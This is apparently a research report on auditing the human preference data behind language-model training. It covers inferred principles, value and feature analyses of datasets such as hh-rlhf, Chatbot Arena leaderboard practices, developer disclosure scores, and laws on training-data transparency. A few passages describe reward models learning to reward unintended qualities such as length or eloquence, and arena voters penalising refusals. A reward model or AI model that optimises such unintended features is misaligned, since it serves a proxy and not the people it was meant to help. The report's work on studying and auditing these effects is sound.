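The researchers describe the first row as a strong preference for overly long responses, but 57% accuracy shows only a mild tendency. The judge also applied the principle to 97% of pairs. It is very unlikely that nearly every pair contains a response that is too long, so the judge was probably just picking the longer one. If so, the row shows that raters leaned toward longer responses, which is a weaker finding than a preference for overly long ones.

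A principle can easily fit a very small sample by accident. In one demonstration, Findeis and colleagues derived personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users from 9 and 12 labels, with no separate test data. If the method tried 100 principles unrelated to a user's taste, each with an even chance of matching any label, there would be an 86% chance that at least one matched eight or more of nine labels. The constitutions for two regional groups in PRISM, based on 30 and 80 pairs, also had no separate test data. One suggests a taste for concise responses and the other for detail, but both are better read as hypotheses to test on new labels.

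### Classifying values and features

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted preference data in *Value Imprint* into seven classes of human values they drew from philosophy and ethics journals. Five researchers labeled 6,501 hh-rlhf items by hand, after reaching a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 on a shared set of 200. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to three full datasets. People checked 500 of its results and found 84% correct.

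| Value | hh-rlhf, chosen | hh-rlhf, rejected | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets center on useful information and under-represent justice, well-being and other social values. This conclusion describes what the conversations cover. The chosen and rejected columns for hh-rlhf are almost identical, but they should differ if the classes captured what raters preferred. Both versions of a conversation contain the same user request, which largely determines the class. The classifier's input was also limited to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so in longer conversations it may have excluded the final response, the only part that differs. For WebGPT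 Comparisons, the researchers used the first answer to each question, whether or not raters had preferred it.

Reading by hand did reveal some offensive chosen responses that the totals don't show, including one that went along with a request to make society less beneficial to women. A developer could remove such items without knowing the raters' overall standard.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied what a reward model had learned from hh-rlhf. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were qualities that a model might learn to reward by accident. The researchers then fitted

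reward = prompt effect + sum of β × feature + error,

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. The β for a feature, which they call its imprint, is the number of points it adds to the reward when the prompt and the other features stay the same. They compared two versions of an open-source reward model, one trained only on other datasets and one trained on hh-rlhf as well. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on this dataset therefore moved the reward toward its stated goal.

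The later version still gave the rejected response the higher reward in 26% of pairs. The researchers call this alignment resistance. The next table divides the pairs by whether each version agreed with the human label. The last column covers only pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness favored one response.

| Reward model agreed with the human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo also agreed |
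|---|---|---|
| Before and after training on hh-rlhf | 48% | 86% |
| Only after | 26% | 74% |
| Only before | 8% | 47% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |

Many of these labels may be noise or minority views, so the word "resistance" may wrongly imply a fault in the reward model. With 63% agreement between raters, the ceiling on accuracy for new pairs is between 63% and 76%. This model reached 74%, but it had trained on some of the pairs used to test it. GPT-4 Turbo tended to disagree with the same labels as the reward model, perhaps because some labels are mistakes or because the two models share a bias from similar training text. GPT-4 Turbo's marks favored neither response in 73% of pairs, so its agreement rates describe only a minority of the data.

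Revel and colleagues also had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell by 3 points. Disagreement became more likely when rewording made the chosen response less positive in tone or the rejected one more positive. This test gives better evidence about cause than the regression because the researchers changed the text themselves, but it tests only the reward model, since the raters never saw the reworded versions.

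### What a dataset is able to measure

Raters can only express a preference between the responses they see. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the dataset contains no information about whether raters like formality. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates measurable preferences, which are the ways paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which response raters choose.

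Their method works from the responses, without a list of principles. It converts the two responses in each pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents its input with a few active features, then learns 32 features, each a recurring kind of difference. About four are active in a typical pair. A language model writes a short description of each feature from five examples, and the researchers keep only the descriptions that also fit other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

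| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| hh-rlhf | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

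The seven datasets in the study often encode opposite preferences. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it on hh-rlhf. Fitting one reward model to a mix of such datasets creates the "hidden context" problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues described, because the model's input doesn't include which community a label came from.

The way developers sample responses also affects what they can learn. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed raters to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in substance. An auditor can check how the responses differ before anyone labels them.

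A few features predicted labels with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing (0.5). The method also found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including the dislike of refusals on Chatbot Arena.

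The Community Alignment dataset identifies its raters by number, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much preferences vary between people. Raters differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. They preferred lists overall, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

### An audit of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) is a website where users compare responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes are a source of training data, and they also determine a continually updated public ranking that AI companies advertise.

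For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They focused more on how the site ran the contest than on what voters liked. They found that some companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the result they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and reports only the highest score, that score will exceed the true one by about two standard errors on average.

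They also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A company can train on the data it receives. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on the related Arena-Hard benchmark went from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

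The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any provider could submit more models for testing. They declined to publish scores for unreleased models because, they said, the public couldn't try those models. They were more open to changing how often each model appears and said they would develop a new sampling method.

Voters also reward behavior that a developer may not want. Movva and colleagues found that when one model correctly refused a harmful request and the other complied, voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. After they reversed those votes and recalculated the ranking, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the usual Elo scale, a 112-point gain raises a model's expected win rate against an evenly matched opponent from 50% to 66%.

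They also trained a reward model on the original votes, and it got 8.9% of the safety questions right on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. Reversing 1,000 labels before training raised this to 46.2% without a clear loss elsewhere. An audit can therefore locate the labels that cause a particular fault, even if it can't explain why people voted as they did.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) offers outsiders a free toolkit for similar work. The paper uses it to measure which personality traits the Chatbot Arena, PRISM and MultiPref datasets encourage, and to compare two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

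### Why several standards can fit the same labels

The two responses in a comparison usually differ in many ways, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered to the rater. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain a dataset equally well. More data helps only if it includes pairs for which those constitutions favor different responses.

Suppose the more detailed response is also the longer one in 95% of pairs, and raters choose the more detailed response 75% of the time, whatever its length. The principle "prefer detail" then matches 75% of the labels, and "prefer length" matches 72.5%. A computer can measure length exactly, but a language model has to judge detail. If it gets 10% of those judgments wrong, "prefer detail" will match only 70% of the labels. Length would then appear to be the better explanation in the audit, although the raters cared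 only about detail.

Most of these audits depend on a language model's judgments. Revel and colleagues found that some feature labels changed when they used a different model. Buyl and colleagues showed GPT-4o the responses in both orders and discarded the few judgments that changed, but this only detects a bias toward one position, not a consistent misreading of "avoid harm". Having people repeat a sample of the judgments, as Obi and colleagues did for their classifier, would help.

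Even an accurate feature may not show why raters preferred a response. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves at the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. Their features describe only the responses, so the regression can't distinguish a dislike of sustainability from a dislike of going off topic. A reward model could also confuse the two and penalize mentions of sustainability even when a user asks about it.

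Some raters in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response, which provides a partial check. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, a language model matched the explanation to at least one of the features active in that pair. It still found a match in 33.3% of cases when the researchers substituted random inactive features, so a match is only moderate evidence that a feature influenced the choice.

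Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct the reasons inferred from their choices. About 900 participants made 20 choices each, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some of them saw short statements about what it implied, such as that they liked emotional depth, and could keep or remove each one. For moral dilemmas, these corrections raised the accuracy of predictions about other choices by 4.5 percentage points. For films, they made no significant difference (−0.7 points), but participants clearly preferred the corrected profile of their tastes. When participants could instead adjust the strength of each statement, accuracy rose by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. People's approval of an explanation is therefore not enough to show that it predicts their choices, and an auditor should test it on choices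 that were not used to produce it.

These studies describe only the data that outsiders had. Developers' private data may come from different raters, instructions and responses, and companies disclose limited information about it. The priorities that Buyl and colleagues found in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from those in hh-rlhf on more than a third of principle pairs. Private preference data could explain that gap, but so could written principles, AI feedback or how the researchers questioned the models.

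## What developers disclose and what an outside audit needs

Outsiders can reanalyze public datasets, but developers keep most of their current comparisons private. An outside audit of the preference standard therefore depends on what developers choose or are forced to disclose.

### Disclosure scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and other institutions, measures how much AI companies disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. The project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists this December 2025 edition as the latest. The scores describe models from early 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

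| Company | How it acquired data (12 indicators) | What the data contain (5 indicators) | How the model should behave (4 indicators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 75% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 67% |

Most companies disclose much more about how they want their models to behave than about the data used to teach that behavior. The average total score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the test changed between those years. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues made several others stricter.

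Two members of the Index team scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score at that stage was about 31, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.75. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after companies responded, so a low score can partly reflect how little effort a company put into the process. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the Index team wrote the other six, including Anthropic's (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

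Three indicators cover data that people create for a model, including preference comparisons. To satisfy them, a developer has to disclose the five largest sources, the instructions given to workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections.

| Company | Score on the three indicators | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 of 3 | Withholds details to protect competitive advantage and intellectual property |
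| OpenAI | 0 of 3 | Discloses nothing and gives no reason |
| Google | 0 of 3 | Withholds sources for security reasons and describes only general labor guidelines |
| IBM | 3 of 3 | Acquired no new human-generated data |

Anthropic had published rater instructions in its early research, but according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, these earned no point because it was unclear whether the company still used them. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI did not disclose whether any third party has direct access to the training data.

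Google confirms that it uses human preference data. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company says it trains reward models on "a representative sample of model responses", but doesn't explain how it produces the sample. An auditor would need to know what the sample represents, because the pool of responses can change which one scores highest.

IBM had no new human judgments to describe, so its full marks don't show that a developer can fully disclose its preference standard. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company licensed data from Scale, a data-labeling firm, and used other developers' models to generate training data, partly for harmlessness. If human comparisons shaped any of that material, the raters' standards may have indirectly influenced IBM's model.

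Even a perfect score would not let outsiders check a developer's preference standard, because none of the 100 indicators covers how many raters judged each comparison, how often they agreed or how the developer combined their answers.

### Open preference data

Lambert states that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections are the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. They contain some of what an auditor needs, including ratings and, in the later versions, preference strength. But HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, and its original release left out the pairs with the most disagreement. MultiPref includes rater IDs, ties and two levels of preference strength.

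Contracts are one obstacle to openness. Lambert reports that data vendors' default terms often prohibit customers from releasing the data they buy. A developer could try to negotiate different terms before collection starts, but afterwards it may need the vendor's permission to release anything.

The way vendors deliver data also makes it hard to work out later which standard raters followed. According to Lambert, a vendor under a typical contract might deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks. The early weeks are partly for calibrating the task, and developers expect to discard more of the data from those weeks. Instructions can be long, with priorities and special cases. If a developer revises them in week three, labels from weeks two and four may follow different standards. An auditor would need every version of the instructions, with dates, and a record of which version applied to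 each label.

### Legal duties

Laws in California and the European Union now require public summaries of training data. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), developers of generative AI must publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories, such as how they acquired and cleaned their data. For labeled datasets, the statute also calls for the types of labels. A developer could apparently meet this requirement by stating that its data include human preference labels, without revealing who gave them or under what instructions.

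OpenAI's summary lists human-labeled data alongside public, licensed, synthetic and user data. Orr describes early summaries in general as vague. xAI challenged the law in federal court, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. The court denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This duty has applied since August 2025, with penalties possible since August 2026. A developer can publish a summary without separating human preferences from model-generated ones, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.

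Article 53 of the Act also requires most developers to keep technical documentation about the training process and the origin and selection of the data. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but Article 53 gives outside researchers no right to see it. A voluntary Code of Practice encourages companies to consider publishing some of it. Neither the public summary nor the documentation has to include individual labels.

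Orr argues that a list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why developers made the choices behind it, and that outsiders need those reasons to contest the choices. The problem is worse for preference comparisons than for copied text. A publisher can at least learn from a list of contents that a model was trained on its books. But a developer could reverse every preference label and still publish the same summary of the data, because the prompts, responses, sources and label types would not change.

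### Records an auditor would need

An older paper, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), lists more specific details about human feedback that developers should disclose so that others can judge the risks. The table compares this list with the records needed to check a preference standard.

| Record | Question it answers | Covered by Casper and colleagues? |
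|---|---|---|
| Dated rater instructions and rating forms | What standard did the developer ask raters to apply? | Partly, under rater training |
| Individual labels with stable anonymous rater IDs | Do the same people dissent in the same way across many comparisons? | No, only a report on consistency between raters |
| Repeated items | Would a rater give the same answer again? | No |
| Ties and abstentions | Did the rater have a preference? | Partly, under type of feedback |
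| Preference strength | How much better did the rater find the winner? | Partly, under type of feedback |
| Filtering rules and discarded labels | Whose judgments did the developer remove, and why? | Partly, under quality checks |
| The pool of sampled responses | What could raters choose between, and how common was each kind of response? | Partly, under selection of examples |
| Rater selection | Whose judgments does the dataset contain? | Yes |

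Casper and colleagues mostly ask developers for descriptions, but an auditor also needs records it can use for new calculations. If five raters split three to two between responses A and B, a report on their agreement would show that four of the ten pairs of raters agreed. With individual labels and stable rater IDs, the auditor could also check whether the two who chose B agreed with each other on similar comparisons.

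Casper and colleagues also ask for the loss function, how it treats disagreement, and the results of tests on the reward model. An auditor needs these because two developers could fit very different reward models to the same labels.

Some of the records an audit needs may not exist. A developer can hand over old instructions and filtering rules if it kept them, but it can't recover ties that the rating form didn't let raters record. Repeating items also requires the original raters, who may have left. Developers would therefore have to plan for an audit when they collect the data.

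A modest sample would be enough to measure disagreement across a whole dataset. Suppose two raters judge each of 1,000 comparisons and one of them judges it again later, giving 3,000 labels. If different raters disagree 37% of the time and the same rater gives conflicting answers 20% of the time, the gap is 17 points, with a 95% margin of about 4 points. The average persistent disagreement, τ, is then about 0.34, plus or minus 0.08. The margin would be wider if only a few people supplied the labels.

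### What role raters are supposed to have

Disagreement among raters can be a fault in one dataset and a legitimate result in another, depending on why the developer consulted them. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extensions of the designers, sources of evidence, and holders of authority.

If raters are extensions of the designers, their job is to apply the developer's standard. A three-to-two split among them then suggests that someone misapplied the instructions or the instructions were unclear. The developer can settle the case by deciding what the standard requires, and can retrain or remove raters who ignore it as ordinary quality control. An auditor would compare the labels with the instructions.

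A developer can use raters as evidence about something beyond their own answers, such as whether a medical claim is correct or what users will find helpful. Two raters who strongly prefer response B may have noticed an error in response A that the others missed, or they may represent a large group of users. An auditor would check whether the raters had the necessary knowledge or resembled the users. When raters are used this way, it makes sense to give more weight to the accurate ones, provided the developer measures accuracy by something other than agreement with the majority.

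If raters hold authority, their choices count as votes do, because the raters are entitled to a say. Removing a rater for an unusual view would then need the same kind of justification as excluding a voter. The auditor would have to examine who was allowed to take part, how the developer combined their judgments, and whether strong objections had any effect.

An agreement rate of 73% would therefore be worrying if raters were applying a clear rule, but might only reflect a divided public if they held authority. An auditor can't tell from the labels which role the developer intended. Anthropic's 2022 raters largely used their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmless", so they fit the role of evidence or authorities better than that of extensions of the designers. Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors written guidelines, which made them closer to extensions.

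A developer can also give raters different roles on the same form, treating their answers as evidence about factual accuracy but as the deciding judgment on tone. The developer should state the role for each question before an auditor sees the results. Otherwise it could dismiss raters who disagree as careless, remove their labels, and present the rest as what people want.

### Comparison with published written standards

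Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, each describing how the company wants its models to behave. Readers can quote a passage, argue that it is wrong and see when the company changes it. They can't do this with a stored comparison, because it records which response the rater preferred but not why.

Published text doesn't show what raters were told. Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for disclosing how its models should behave, but none for disclosing its instructions to the people who create data. Raters might work from the published document, a shortened version or something quite different.

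Raters and AI graders also have to interpret the principles. Buyl and colleagues found that principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs they studied, so even a rater who tries to follow all of them has to decide which matters more. Two companies could publish identical principles and still train their models to resolve these conflicts differently.

An auditor could test how a standard is applied by asking independent readers to judge a sample of stored comparisons using only the standard's published text. If the readers' true rate of agreement with the stored labels is about 80%, 250 comparisons would measure it to within 5 percentage points. To get 250 comparisons in which principles conflict, the auditor would need a random sample of about 1,250 to 1,700, or a way to find such cases in advance.

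An audit that compares independent readers' judgments with the stored labels also needs to measure how often the readers agree with each other. If two readers agree 80% of the time, a 78% match with the labels does not suggest that the developer departed from its standard. A 60% match would, unless the original raters had seen information that the readers lacked.

This test covers only the labels. The auditor would still have to check whether the reward model and the finished language model follow the same standard, since training either one can introduce errors.

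### Confidentiality and access for auditors

Companies have several reasons to keep these records private, but each applies to only some of the records. Privacy matters most for individual labels and gives no reason to withhold instructions or filtering rules. Even without a name, hundreds of choices linked to one rater could reveal political or religious views, and prompts or written explanations might identify the rater. A developer can reduce the risk by giving raters new IDs in each release, removing free text and reporting background traits only in broad groups.

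Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold rating instructions, because good ones take time and money to develop. It is not decisive, since OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing their training data. Copyright is less of a concern for comparisons, because developers usually commission them and have their own models write the responses.

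Google objects that detailed disclosure could help attackers reconstruct or manipulate training data. This is plausible for public voting sites, where anyone who knows the filtering rules could try to cast votes that pass them. It is less convincing for the number of raters per comparison or their rate of agreement, since neither gives an attacker a way to insert data. Wan and colleagues make a similar argument about protection against model theft. Google and Anthropic both disclose enough about their measures against model theft to earn credit for them, although both cite security when they withhold other information.

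A developer could let auditors analyze the records on its own systems and publish only the combined results. IBM gave the auditing firm Schellman access to its training data for ISO 42001 certification without releasing the data to the public. IBM keeps the data in a store with access controls and a log of who uses it. But ISO 42001 covers how a company manages AI, so the certificate doesn't show whether anyone examined a preference standard.

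Confidential access also gives developers new ways to game an audit. A developer that knows auditors will measure rater agreement can raise it by removing dissenting raters beforehand, and one that chooses the sample can leave out its most contested comparisons. Auditors would need the original labels as well as the filtered ones, and they should draw the sample themselves. They should also choose which items raters judge again, without telling the raters or the developer in advance.

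The public would still have to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for future work. A contract could reduce this problem by specifying in advance which results the auditor will publish, including unfavorable ones. The developer could check the text for personal data and trade secrets but should not be able to block the findings.
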